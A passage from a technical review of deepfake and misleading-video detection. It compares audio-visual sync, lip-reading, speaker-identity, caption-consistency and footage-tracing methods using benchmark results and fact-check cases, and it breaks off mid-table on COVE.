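If the minister's sound runs two frames late throughout, the most likely delays are 2, 2, 2, 2, which the second network predicts easily. If someone has dubbed her, the delays might be 2, −7, 11, 0, and the network's prediction errors add up.

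Feng and colleagues trained both networks only on real talking faces, from either LRS2 (97,000 videos) or LRS3 (120,000), and tested on FakeAVCeleb. The version trained on LRS2 averaged an AUC of 94.5% over the four categories with an altered picture. The average fell to 86.0% when they used only the size of the delays and ignored their order, so much of the information is evidently in how the delays change over time.

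They compared the anomaly detector with detectors trained on the other categories of FakeAVCeleb. RealForensics, which Haliassos and colleagues had pretrained on real faces before training it on fakes, averaged 97.1%. Two others did slightly worse than the anomaly detector and were less consistent. In the category that combines FSGAN face swaps with redrawn mouths, three of the five detectors trained on fakes scored below 70%, while the anomaly detector scored 94.3%. These results therefore support training on real footage more for its consistency than for a higher best score.

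Learning from real footage how voice and face agree does not guarantee good detection, though. Feng and colleagues also adapted the first training stage of RealForensics and used the similarity of voice and face directly as a score, which had an average AUC of 59.2%.

The detector did worst on the case closest to the minister's replaced voice, genuine pictures with a cloned voice. Its AUC there was 71.6% after training on LRS2 and 80.5% after LRS3. This is surprising, because the detector looks for sound out of step with the mouth. A possible explanation is that the clones in FakeAVCeleb speak the same words as the originals at a slightly different pace. The delay between sound and mouth would then drift gradually, and a network that predicts each frame from the last would easily follow it. A dub with different words should be easier to catch, but FakeAVCeleb has none.

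Feng and colleagues trained their detector without fakes, but they used fakes to choose its design. They compared several versions on FakeAVCeleb, and the main one is the version that scored best there. This choice probably has only a small effect on results from a different dataset. Still, the detector "needs no fakes" only for training, because developers need some fakes to test whether it works.

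### Comparing what the voice and the lips say

Lip movements can be in time with the audio and still not match the words. *SpeechForensics* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares the speech content of the audio and the video. Its detector uses AV-HuBERT, an existing network trained on 433 hours of real video from LRS3 and 1,326 hours from VoxCeleb2.

During that training, the software hides stretches of the mouth video and the sound, and the network has to predict which of a fixed set of speech units belongs in each gap. The units come from grouping similar stretches of sound, so nobody has to transcribe anything. Sometimes the network receives only the video or only the sound, and it has to assign either one to the same set of units. This puts lips and sound into a common form, so they can be compared. To fill the gaps, the network also has to use context from the rest of the sentence.

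To check a clip, the software runs the network twice, once on the mouth alone and once on the sound alone. Each run gives a list of numbers for every frame. The software calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated, and averages it over the clip. It repeats this for a range of constant delays between sound and picture and keeps the highest average. A low result means the clip is probably fake. In the collections that Liang and colleagues plotted, a value of about 0.3 separated most fakes from real clips.

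They ran the same tests on RealForensics, which they trained on FaceForensics++, and on the detector from Feng and colleagues. The figures are AUCs. For the test on FaceForensics++, they trained RealForensics on three of the manipulation methods and tested it on the fourth.

| Detector | Training | FaceForensics++ | FakeAVCeleb | KoDF (Korean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealForensics | Real and fake | 98.1% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
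| Feng and colleagues | Real only | 58.2% | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SpeechForensics | Real only | 97.6% | 99.0% | 91.7% |

SpeechForensics was ahead by 7 to 9 points on the two collections that were new to RealForensics, which is the best support for the view that a detector doesn't need to train on fakes. The choice of test clips may help explain the low scores in the middle row. FaceForensics++ consists of face swaps and transferred expressions, many of which keep the mouth roughly in time with the original sound, and Feng and colleagues had warned that their detector doesn't suit such fakes. They had reported 86.9% on KoDF, but on only 200 clips, in which every fake had a mouth generated from sound. Liang and colleagues used thousands of clips and included face swaps.

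To see whether long context mattered, Liang and colleagues also built a version limited to five frames at a time, about as much as SyncNet uses. It scored a respectable 88.7% on FaceForensics++, but its AUC was close to zero on clips altered by the lip-redrawing program Wav2Lip. That is much worse than guessing, and means that almost every fake scored as a better match than the real clips. Wav2Lip makes lips fit the sound over short stretches, perhaps more neatly than real lips do. The full version, which uses whole sentences as context, scored 100% on the same clips.

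Although the training data were mostly English, its AUC was between 97% and 100% for each group of languages in FaceForensics++, including Arabic, Russian and Tagalog. Blur, compression, noise and four other kinds of damage lowered its average AUC by 3.5 points, compared with 7.6 for RealForensics. Noise in the picture lowered the AUC most, to an average of 80.8% over five levels of severity.

All these checks involve a trade-off, because tolerating faults in genuine footage also makes fakes harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues allowed the delay between voice and lips to vary during a clip, as it might in a badly encoded upload, the AUC on FaceForensics++ dropped from 97.6% to 93.7%. Their explanation is that the extra freedom lets the software find a good alignment for fakes too.

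The 99.0% doesn't cover the minister's replaced voice, because Liang and colleagues were studying altered faces and left out the FakeAVCeleb clips with a genuine picture and a cloned voice. The table also has no test of a dub with different words, although a good result would be natural to expect there because the lip movements wouldn't match the new speech. Short edits are another gap, because they barely change the average similarity over a clip. If the minister's genuine frames had a similarity of 0.5 and the roughly eight frames of "now" had 0, the average over a ten-second clip would fall from 0.50 to 0.48. In a retest by Smeu and colleagues, SpeechForensics scored 98.8% on FakeAVCeleb but 68.8% on AV-Deepfake1M, where the fakes change individual words. The detector from Feng and colleagues scored 84.5% and 54.3%.

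Long silences and background music also weaken the check, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't be used if the mouth is off camera.

The same network can be used for lip-reading. When Liang and colleagues had it transcribe the mouths in FaceForensics++, genuine lips gave sentences close to the soundtrack, while those in fakes often gave nonsense. Bohacek and Farid (2024) built a detector on this comparison in *Lost in Translation* and found that transcripts of sound and picture differ much more in fakes with redrawn lips than in authentic videos. A fact-checker may prefer a pair of transcripts to a similarity score because readers can understand them. If the voice says "we will raise fares" and the lips appear to say "fares will not rise", the lip transcript may even recover what the minister really said.

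### Does the voice belong to this person?

None of the checks so far depends on who is speaking. An impersonator dressed as the minister will pass all of them, because the lips on screen do produce the sound.

Haliassos and colleagues point out that networks for speech content and networks for identity learn from opposite kinds of example. A network learns content by comparing different moments of one video, so the speaker's identity is no help. It learns identity by matching a person's face with the same person's voice from another moment, so it can't rely on the words. A single network can learn both, but a content check usually discards the information about the speaker that an identity check needs.

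One kind of identity check needs no reference footage of the person. *Voice-Face Homogeneity Tells Deepfake* (2022) builds on research showing that people can form a picture of someone's appearance from their voice, and vice versa. The method trains a network to match voices and faces on general video, then fine-tunes it on deepfakes, so it only partly avoids training on fakes. Liang and colleagues quote an AUC of 82.5% for it on FakeAVCeleb. Voices and faces are also only loosely linked. The check might catch a young man's voice on an elderly woman, but many voices would suit the minister, including a good clone of her own.

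Comparing a clip with genuine recordings of the same person is more demanding but more informative. The detector in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (2022) learns from real videos of many people what distinguishes one speaker from another. Given about ten authentic videos of a person, it can check whether a new clip fits. It needs no fakes in training and no retraining for each new person, though its accuracy drops on faces in profile. In *Referee*, Boo, Lee and Lee (2025) use only one reference example and report an AUC of 99.4% on KoDF.

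*PIA* looks for identity changes within the clip itself, with no reference. A face-recognition network turns each frame into a list of numbers. In real videos, the distance between the lists for consecutive frames stays stable at about 2 to 6, while in fakes it jumps to between 8 and 12, mostly in the opening frames. These jumps could be a by-product of how the dataset was made, as the silence at the start of FakeAVCeleb's cloned soundtracks turned out to be. The check doesn't help with dubs or impersonators, because the face stays the same throughout.

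### Watch Those Words: how one person says one word

People have habitual movements that go with particular words. Barack Obama, for example, tilts his head when he says "Hi", as in "Hi, everybody". *Watch Those Words* (Agarwal, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector built on such habits and intended to catch both deepfakes and cheapfakes such as swapped audio and lookalikes.

The software transcribes the speech and finds the frames in which each word occurs. In those frames it tracks 25 measurements, which cover the strength of 17 facial muscle movements (such as raising the chin), the rotation and position of the head, and the spread of the lips. For each measurement it keeps only the range, the largest value minus the smallest. A small classifier for that word and that person estimates how likely the movement is to be genuine. The clip's score is the geometric mean of its word scores,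 which is the nth root of the product of n scores.

Training did involve fakes, but most took almost no effort to make. Agarwal and colleagues paired each person's real videos with the wrong soundtrack. They also made a second set in which Wav2Lip redrew the mouth to fit the soundtrack, to stop the classifiers from relying on the lips alone. They trained on two and a half to eighteen hours of real footage for each of six people: Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the talk-show hosts John Oliver and Conan O'Brien. That gave about 800 word classifiers per person.

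The tests used ten-second clips, and the figures below are average AUCs. LipForensics looks for unnatural mouth movements without using the sound, and ID-Reveal checks how a person moves. The phoneme version is the paper's own detector with single sounds in place of words.

| Detector | Swapped audio | Wav2Lip | Impersonators | Face swaps | Lip-redrawn fakes found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
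| LipForensics | 50% | 98% | 43% | 81% | 95% |
| ID-Reveal | 50% | 66% | 85% | 78% | 61% |
| Phoneme version | 95% | 96% | 61% | 58% | 98% |
| *Watch Those Words* | 92% | 94% | 90% | 87% | 97% |

Detectors that ignore sound inevitably score 50% on swapped audio, because they cannot notice a change of soundtrack. In the last two rows, single sounds are enough to detect a mismatch between voice and mouth, and work slightly better than whole words. But they fail on impersonators, whose sounds and lips agree, whereas whole words also capture something about the person.

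Swapped audio and Wav2Lip were both in the training data, so the 92% and 94% are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar manipulations. Impersonators, face swaps and the online fakes were not in the training data, and 87% to 97% on those is a strong result. The impersonator test is small, though, with two to eleven minutes of footage per person, mostly from comedy sketches. Comedians exaggerate, and a studio sketch differs from a weekly presidential address in many ways besides the performer. A careful impersonator speaking from a copy of the president's lectern might be harder to detect.

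A single altered word is again a problem, though a smaller one than with a plain average. The minister's clip has 22 words. If 21 of them scored 0.9 and "now" scored 0.1, the geometric mean would be 0.81 instead of 0.90. Whether that drop raises an alarm depends on how much the scores of her genuine clips vary. The software also skips any word it has no classifier for, and it has classifiers only for words the person says about once an hour or more.

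Variation between genuine clips of the same person is a concern. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the average AUC was 97% for Obama, whose videos were mostly formal addresses, and 88% for O'Brien, who was recorded in interviews, monologues and exchanges with the audience. A politician known mainly from speeches could easily look unlike herself in a relaxed interview. The tests covered only English, and the face tracking works best when the speaker faces the camera.

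The method also needs enough footage of the person in question. Classifiers trained on five of the six people and tested on the sixth had AUCs between 56% and 72% on Wav2Lip fakes, so the habits they learned don't carry over to other people. The average AUC on these fakes rose from 62% with six minutes of training video to 88% with 1.3 hours, and hardly improved after that. A minister has that much recorded speech, but a local official or a private citizen probably doesn't. The footage also has to be authentic, and somebody has to say whom the clip is supposed to show before the software can choose which classifiers to use.

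## The case for comparing the caption with the speech and the picture

Checks of voice, mouth and speaker can't catch the minister's unedited clip with the caption "Minister confirms fare rise". Supporters of caption comparison argue that a false caption often contradicts something the speaker says or the camera shows, and that software can now process captions, speech and pictures. The approach targets real footage with a false caption, the most common kind in the Community Notes count, and it can show a fact-checker the caption next to the sentence that contradicts it. It doesn't help with captions that contradict nothing in the post, such as a false date on an old clip.

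### From a post to a contradiction

The software begins by turning the post into text. A speech recogniser transcribes the soundtrack, optical character recognition extracts headlines and subtitles from the picture, and a vision model describes a sample of frames. For example, Phan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking at Scale*, describe a system that uses OpenAI's Whisper for the transcript and a Google tool to pick representative frames. A language model can then extract who did what, where and when from each text. For the minister's clip, the result might look like this:

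| | Caption | Speech | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | The minister | "We" | A woman at a lectern |
| **What** | Fares will rise | Fares will not rise | Someone is speaking |
| **Where** | – | – | A press room |
| **When** | – | The day after a vote | – |

The last step is to test each pair of columns for contradictions. Here only the caption and the speech conflict, and only about what will happen. Most other cells are empty or compatible, which is typical. A caption that placed the event in Lisbon would pass this test, because the table doesn't mention a city anywhere else.

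To compare the caption with the speech, developers use natural language inference, in which a model classifies one sentence as supporting another, contradicting it or doing neither. Measuring similarity isn't enough, because "Minister confirms fare rise" and "Minister rules out fare rise" are on the same subject and share most of their words, so both resemble the speech. The model also has to consider the whole passage, because the minister does say "we will raise fares in May", which supports the false caption when the "if" before it is left out.

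Mistakes add up across the steps. If each of four steps were right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, all four would be right only 81% of the time. A single mistake can also reverse the verdict. If the speech recogniser transcribes "not" as "now", for example, the false caption matches the transcript.

Place and time are harder to extract than words. To estimate a location, Phan and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcript, search results and the coordinates of similar-looking pictures, then keep the candidate that best fits the frames. Their system searches the web for the date, since footage rarely shows when it was filmed.

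### False subtitles on foreign speech

Subtitles are the best case for this approach, because each one is a claim about what the speaker is saying at that moment. Viewers who don't know the language can't check it, but software can transcribe the speech, translate it and compare the two line by line. Suppose the minister speaks Portuguese and someone adds false English subtitles:

| Translation of the speech | Subtitle | Comparison |
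|---|---|---|
| Good morning. | Good morning. | Same |
| If parliament ends the subsidy, we will raise fares in May. | We will raise fares in May. | The subtitle omits the condition |
| Parliament voted last night, and fares will not rise. | Parliament voted last night, and fares will rise. | Contradiction |

The last line is easy to catch, but the middle one is harder because the subtitle is a fragment of what she said, and a model could reasonably output "neither".

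Documented cases are usually cruder than this. In April 2026 a clip of the Saudi foreign minister, Faisal bin Farhan, circulated with a caption about the end of reliance on the United States. The fact-checking site Lead Stories ran his Arabic speech through three automatic translation tools, and none of them produced the words in the caption (*Saudi Foreign Minister Did Not Say the Era of Relying on the US Has Ended*, 2026). According to the translation, he said his country finds its interests in both the West and the East. The site also found a longer recording, uploaded in December 2022.

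People often put false subtitles on Vladimir Putin's speeches. *Chinese subtitles of Putin's speech threatening Japan are fabricated* (2024), from the Hong Kong fact-checking project Annie Lab, covers a 17-second clip on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which the subtitles had him threatening to wipe Japan off the map. The footage in these videos came from a 2023 meeting with war veterans and a 2024 speech after a terrorist attack in Moscow. Full Fact's *Fake subtitles show Putin and Erdogan 'warning America' over Israel support* describes old clips of both presidents with invented English subtitles. One of the posts had more than a million views on X.

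Full Fact's *Putin video discussing Russian ties with Yemen has fake subtitles* describes another case. Putin was thanking citizens for voting, and the Kremlin's English transcript doesn't mention Yemen. Some versions of the video pause after 54 seconds and then repeat the beginning. If the subtitles continued with new text during the repeat, a program could detect that the same Russian sentences had two different translations, without needing a correct translation.

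Forgers can combine false subtitles with editing. Annie Lab (2023) found a video made from parts of a 55-minute address Putin gave in February 2022, with fabricated Chinese subtitles about Russia joining the war between Israel and Hamas. Comparing the subtitles with the speech should still work, because the cuts rearranged Putin's Russian sentences but didn't make them match the Chinese text.

Fact-checkers found the mismatch by hand in all these cases, so the cases are evidence that such contradictions exist and that rough machine translation can be enough to find them. They can't be used to estimate how often software would miss a false subtitle or flag an honest one. False alarms are a real possibility because translators disagree. CGTN's *Reality, mistranslated* (2026) discusses viral English subtitles on remarks in Somali by the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar, and a disputed translation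 of Chinese factory workers' conversation in the French programme *Cash Investigation*. CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and not a neutral source on reporting about a Chinese factory. Still, a detector that treated every difference in translation as a forgery would flag too many honest subtitles to be useful to a newsroom.

A forger can also remove speech that contradicts the caption. Malashenko (2026), in *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'*, checked a fake Euronews report that used footage of a real rally without its original sound, so only the full recording could show that Magyár had not used the phrase.

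Replacing the speech is even more effective. In August 2026 a video appeared to show a migrant, supposedly just rescued from the English Channel, saying in English that he wanted money, a free house and an "English woman". According to Malashenko's *FAKE Video REPLACED African Migrant's Original Words* (2026), the man had spoken Arabic, two years earlier, and hadn't mentioned English women. An online detection tool indicated that someone had used AI to replace his words. The new speech agreed with the false caption, so comparing the two would have revealed no mismatch.

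### A second transcript from the lips

If the speaker's mouth is visible, software can produce a transcript from the lip movements alone. Bohacek and Farid compare this transcript with one made from the sound to detect redrawn lips. They tested their method on their own dataset and on fakes in circulation, with clips of various lengths and resolutions.

The speech recogniser and the lip-reader have to work separately. Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024) point out in *DiMoDif* that a system given both sound and picture uses each to fill gaps in the other. It would therefore hide the mismatch that the detector needs to find.

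Koutlis and Papadopoulos also tested a basic version of the idea. They counted the edits needed to turn one transcript into the other and divided by the combined length of the two texts, which gives 0% for identical texts and 100% for completely different ones. They then used that percentage as the detector's score, with these results:

| Dataset | Altered part of the clip | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | All of it | 93.3% |
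| LAV-DF | A short stretch | 77.8% |
| AV-Deepfake1M | A stretch about half as long, on average | 62.8% |

The minister's altered word shows why the score falls. If someone changed "not" to "now" in the sound but left her lips alone, perfect transcripts of the sound and the lips would differ by one letter in about 125, and the score would be below 1%. But lip-reading is far from perfect, and some genuine videos in these collections scored above 80%, so no threshold can separate a one-letter forgery from errors of that size. Koutlis and Papadopoulos's own detector, which compares lips and sound frame by frame and trains on fakes, reached 96.3% on AV-Deepfake1M.

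The basic version also did badly on the FakeAVCeleb clips that pair a genuine picture with a cloned voice, with an AUC of 65.6%. The clones repeat the original words, so the transcripts should agree. This weakness therefore matters less when a forger makes someone appear to say something new.

For muted or dubbed clips such as those of Magyár and the migrant, lip-reading would need a single, clearly visible speaker, a large enough face and software that covers the language. Rally footage often fails at least one of these requirements.

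### COVID-VTS: posts with one wrong part

Liu, Yacoob and Shrivastava (2023) ran the main test of comparing caption, speech and picture together, in *COVID-VTS*. They collected more than 100,000 English-language video posts about the pandemic from Twitter, kept mostly those from verified accounts, and removed posts that expressed only an opinion or feeling. They then checked by hand that the text of each remaining post (the claim) fitted its video. The videos average 26.5 seconds. About 88% have speech and 77% have on-screen text.

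The finished dataset has 10,000 pairs of a video and a claim, half of them genuine. In the other half, one of three parts is the odd one out:

- **The claim.** A language model trained on tweets replaces one element of the event. In a claim that a new variant "could dent economic recovery", for instance, "dent" becomes "facilitate".
- **The speech.** The software finds the sentences in the transcript that most resemble the claim and changes a name or an event in them. If a video has no speech, it receives a transcript from another post that mentions some of the same people or things.
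- **The video.** The software swaps the video for a similar-looking one from another post.

These fakes were easy to make because the whole process is automatic and mostly involves editing text. Even the altered speech is an edited transcript, so nobody had to clone a voice. The test therefore doesn't cover synthetic sound, and it probably doesn't favor any particular speech generator.

These manipulations are hard to spot because they leave nearly everything true. A 19-word claim may have only one wrong word, and a swapped video still shows the right kind of scene. If a detector measures overall similarity, its score barely changes.

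Liu and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts. In some earlier datasets, language models had written all the fake claims, so a detector could recognise them without looking at the video. Liu and colleagues' own generator often used the same replacement words, such as "produce" and "increase", so they kept only one claim for each word and replaced the rest with real claims from similar posts. That should help, but none of the detectors in their comparison reads only the claim, so they didn't directly test whether any shortcut remained.

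Their detector, TwtrDetective, converts the frames and the three texts (claim, transcript and on-screen text) into lists of numbers. An "event alert" component gives extra weight to words that express an event or name its participants. The detector then gives a consistency score to each pair among the claim, the speech and the video, and uses the scores to identify the altered part. If the claim and the video agree but the speech fits neither, the detector identifies the speech as the altered part.

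| Detector | Accuracy on COVID-VTS |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Best earlier detector | 62.7% |
| TwtrDetective | 68.1% |
| TwtrDetective without event alert | 64.4% |
| TwtrDetective without claim–video comparison | 66.6% |
| TwtrDetective without claim–speech comparison | 67.2% |
| TwtrDetective without speech–video comparison | 67.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

Removing the comparison of claim and speech lowered the score by only 0.9 points, which seems to count against the idea that false captions contradict the speech. Liu and colleagues explain that the altered sentences are a small part of a long transcript and so are hard to find. The test set also has only about 1,000 pairs, so 0.9 points is roughly nine of them, and chance alone could produce that difference. Removing event alert lowered the score by 3.7 points, which is better evidence and suggests that knowing which words to check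 matters more than adding another pair to compare.

People made mistakes on about one pair in six. Some of those errors were probably unavoidable, because the software chose each altered claim for contradicting the original claim, which doesn't guarantee that anything in the video contradicts it. One of TwtrDetective's errors was on a post about a protest against vaccine mandates, in which the speech came from a report on a similar protest in another country. The picture alone did little to show whether the crowd was in Australia, Germany or Austria.

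TwtrDetective scored slightly higher, 72.6%, on VIOLIN, a collection of television and film clips with claims written by people. Only about 10% of VIOLIN's sentences contain a name, compared with 91% in COVID-VTS. News posts often contain names, and software can't check a name against a picture unless it recognises the person or place.

### M3A: from perfect scores to guessing

In *M3A*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked on a much larger scale. They collected about 708,000 news posts from the accounts of 60 news organisations, including 182,000 with text, picture, sound and video, and made more than six million fakes from the collection. Some fakes have names changed in the text, and others have one part replaced with material from a different news post or from a generator.

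To see how well existing networks cope, they used ImageBind and LanguageBind, which convert text, pictures, sound and video into comparable lists of numbers. On top of each they trained a small classifier for each type of fake, with equal numbers of real and fake posts. These are the AUCs for posts with all four parts:

| What the fake changes | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated picture, sound or video | 100% | 100% |
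| Text written by a language model | 90% | 50% |
| All names in the text | 91% | 50% |
| Only names of places | 81% | 50% |
| Only names of people | 79% | 50% |
| Only names of organisations | 72% | 50% |
| Sound from another post | 63% | 63% |
| Video from another post | 50% | 72% |

The perfect scores in the top row are not evidence that consistency checking works. Generated pictures tend to match the text well, because the generator worked from that text and Xu and colleagues kept the best match of several. In a related test on posts with only text and a picture, they used two networks without any training on the fakes and counted how often the genuine picture matched the text better than the generated one. It did so 55% of the time with one network and 40% with the other. They attribute the high scores after training to the classifiers learning to detect textures and patterns left by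 the generators.

The LanguageBind classifier scored 50% on every kind of fake in which only the text differed, including text written by a language model, which the ImageBind classifier detected fairly well. The LanguageBind classifier seems to have learned nothing useful from the text, so I would not use its score to judge how hard changed names are to detect. ImageBind's 72% to 91% is more informative, but even those scores may be partly due to odd-sounding text, because the software picked the replacement names at random from a list of common ones.

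The bottom rows are closest to real out-of-context video, and neither network does well on both. This is partly because Xu and colleagues used the same two networks to choose the most similar replacement, so each network had to find mismatches that it had itself rated as close matches.

*Video Misinformation Detection* (Braun, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 papers and found that detectors are normally given a single score for "fake". Most datasets label each video only as real or fake, so a good result doesn't show whether a detector found the kind of deception it was built to find. A detector advertised as checking captions could be relying on the style of the text. That risk probably also applies to detectors tested on *FMNV* (2025), a dataset of news videos whose fakes come from language models.

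### AVID: can current models notice that sound and picture disagree?

General-purpose AI models can now take in video and sound directly, so separate transcription and description steps may become unnecessary. *AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models notice a conflict. Its videos have no captions, so it only checks speech and other sound against the picture, which is the comparison that matters when a forger adds a narrator's voice to real footage.

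The researchers started with YouTube videos whose sound and picture belong together, and divided each into segments with a visible speaker, a narrator or no speech. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to suggest a suitable mismatch between sound and picture for each segment, people reviewed the suggestions, and software altered the sound. In one example, a cooking lesson replaced the narration over footage of a para-athlete's triathlon. Other mismatches include a man speaking with a woman's voice, sound shifted by up to three seconds, cheerful music over a sad scene, and the sound of rain in a dry room. Only some of them, such as the false narration, resemble the misleading posts that fact-checkers deal with.

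One part of the test consists of clips averaging 15 seconds, half of them altered. The other consists of whole videos averaging about four minutes, three quarters of which contain at least one altered stretch. For each video, the model had to answer whether sound and picture conflict.

| Model | Short clips, accuracy | Whole videos, accuracy | Whole videos, overlap with altered stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
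| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 75% | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | 52.6% | 75.3% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 81.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7% | 84.9% | 26.2% |
| AVID-Qwen (Qwen3-Omni after training on AVID) | 61.3% | 78.2% | 36.1% |

The whole-video scores make the models look better than they are. Qwen3-Omni's 75.3% is no better than answering "yes" every time, and Video-SALMONN 2 scored 25% because it almost always answered "no". The short clips are a fairer test, and the best model was wrong on three in ten of them. Reviewers had removed conflicts that people couldn't identify, so few of these errors come from impossible questions.

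The last column measures localisation. It divides the time the model's answer and the altered stretch share by the total time either covers. If the conflict lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 15 to 25, they share 5 seconds out of 15, which gives 33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 26%, so a fact-checker would still have to watch most of the video. Training on AVID raised Qwen3-Omni from 9% to 36%, but the training used the same kinds of artificial conflict as the test.

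Genuine posts would probably cause more false alarms than the unaltered videos in AVID, because Chen and colleagues took those videos from a collection chosen for good agreement between sound and picture. News reports often run narration about a budget over footage of a street, and people add cheerful music to all sorts of clips. A model that has learned to flag such mismatches would also flag many honest videos.

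## The case for tracing the original footage

Suppose a video of farmers marching through a city is captioned "Farmers protest in Prague this morning" but was filmed in Warsaw two years ago. The marchers are farmers, their chants match their lips, and nobody mentions a city or a date, so comparing the sound, picture and caption finds no conflict. Supporters of tracing argue that the proof that the caption is false lies outside the post, in where and when the footage first appeared.

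An earlier copy sets the latest possible date for the recording. If a news site published footage of a march two years ago, the same footage can't have been filmed this morning. This holds whatever software the forger used, and a fact-checker can show it to readers by linking to both copies. Failing to find an earlier copy proves much less, because the footage may be new or the search may have missed the original.

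### COSMOS: two captions for one picture

Most research on tracing deals with photographs. In *COSMOS* (2021), Aneja, Bregler and Nießner describe how the baseline from the 2021 cheapfakes competition decides whether a picture's two captions conflict:

1. The software replaces names in both captions with general terms, so "Warsaw" becomes "location".
2. A detection program marks up to ten objects in the picture. One network turns each object into a list of 300 numbers, and another does the same for each caption.
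3. To score a caption against an object, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It assumes that the caption refers to the object with the highest score.
4. The software divides the area that the two chosen objects share by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.5, it treats them as the same object.
5. A language network rates how similar the captions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If they refer to the same object and their similarity is below 0.5, the output is "out of context".

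In training, the loss for each picture is max(0, S_random − S_own + margin), where S_own is the score of the picture's own caption and S_random is the score of a caption from another picture. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero when S_own is 3 and S_random is 1. If S_own is 1.5 instead, the loss is 0.5, so training continues to push the two scores apart.

The object test prevents some false alarms, because two captions can mean different things without conflicting. One might describe a banner at the front of the march and the other the church behind it. On 1,700 test pictures, the full system was 85% accurate, compared with 77% for a language network that only compared the captions.

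The rule works badly when footage of one protest is presented as another. "Farmers protest in Warsaw" and "Farmers protest in Prague" are identical without the names, and differ by only one word with them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap-fake Detection with LLM using Prompt Engineering*, add that similarity can also be low for compatible captions when one is much more detailed. They had GPT-3.5 answer six questions about each pair, such as whether the subject was the same, and trained a small classifier on the answers and the similarity scores. It was 89.4% accurate on 500 test pictures, compared with 83.9% for COSMOS. They chose that classifier from three by its score on the same 500 pictures, so the real gain is probably a little smaller.

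Neither system determines which caption is false. Both also leave out the hardest part of the work, which is finding the second caption.

### Why text alone can score well

A detector can also do well on such data without using the picture. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with two captions, one about a lobsterman's rare catch and the other reading "These are not genuine photographs of a purple lobster." The second sounds like a fact-check, and a program could learn to flag such wording. *MultiCaption* (2026) reports many direct negations and similar giveaways in an earlier dataset's out-of-context captions.

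The choice of examples is another cause. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) examined 200 random pairs from the COSMOS test set. In 41% of them, the picture was only loosely connected with a false claim, such as a picture on a related theme shown with a claim about dead people voting. Someone can refute such a claim without the picture. Their test set, VERITE, has 1,000 pairs based on fact-checks. It excludes loosely illustrated claims and removes words such as "allegedly". Each picture and caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, so a program that reads only the caption can do no better than guess.

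Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, had used the same kind of balancing for captions on a much larger scale. They started from photographs and captions published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Software then gave each caption a wrong picture from the same collection, chosen in one of four ways:

- The picture fits the words of the caption.
- The picture's own caption has a similar meaning but names nobody and nothing in common.
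- The picture shows the person named in the caption, but at a different event.
- The picture shows the same type of scene, such as a damaged road, but from another event.

The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart. Random mismatches would have been too easy, because CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, picked the right picture from five about 97% of the time when the wrong ones were random. Luo and colleagues therefore filtered the new pairs until CLIP picked the right picture from two only half the time.

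Luo and colleagues had a good reason to leave the captions unaltered. In an earlier dataset, software had swapped names in news articles, and they trained a text-only model on just those names to pick the genuine article from two. On one part of the data, the model was 90% accurate, compared with 93% for the original system, which also used pictures. On another part, it was 96% accurate, compared with 76% for the original system.

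Without search engines, people recognised 96% of the genuine pairs but only 35% of the mismatched ones. Their most common mistake was to accept a plausible picture, as the creator of an out-of-context post hopes they will.

Balancing the captions didn't remove every shortcut. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark, reports that text alone often gives enough signal there too, largely because of how the benchmark was built. For NewsCLIPpings, web search introduced a new shortcut. In *Similarity over Factuality* (2024), Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues searched the web with a picture and its caption, then measured six similarities among the picture, the caption and the best results. MUSE, a small classifier trained only on those six numbers, was 90.0% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the best earlier system, which was far more complicated.

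This works because the test pictures come from famous news sites, so a search often returns the article the genuine pair came from. The classifier learns to label a post as true if it resembles the search results. This is a crude form of tracing. It fails when the forger keeps the right story but changes one name, date or place, and accuracy fell on such pictures.

### COVE: work out the context, then judge the caption

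A fact-checker normally asks where and when someone took the picture before judging the caption. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, built a system that follows this order. For a photograph of the Warsaw march captioned as Prague, it would go through these steps:

1. A reverse image search looks for copies of the photograph and collects the captions published with them. A second search uses the caption to find pictures. Fixed rules settle the easiest cases, for example when the caption exactly matches one that came with the photograph elsewhere.
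2. The software looks for people, places and objects with Wikipedia pages that may appear in the picture, such as a well-known palace behind the crowd.
3. A vision model describes the whole picture, the people in it and the separate objects.
4. A language model, Llama 3, uses all this to fill in seven items: source, date, location, motivation (why someone took the picture), people, things and event. If the evidence gives no answer, it has to write "Unknown".
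5. If the date or the location is missing, the model writes up to three questions that might help, such as "When did farmers march in Warsaw?", and answers them from Wikipedia.
6. The model compares the caption with the completed list. Here the location would be Warsaw, so the verdict would be "out of context".

Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE on NewsCLIPpings and on 5Pils-OOC, a set of 624 photographs from real fact-checks, many of them from India and Ethiopia. Each of these photographs has one false caption that circulated and one accurate caption that GPT-4 wrote from the fact-check. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. SNIFFER, RED-DOT and AITR are earlier systems that also use web evidence.

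| System | NewsCLIPpings | 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% |
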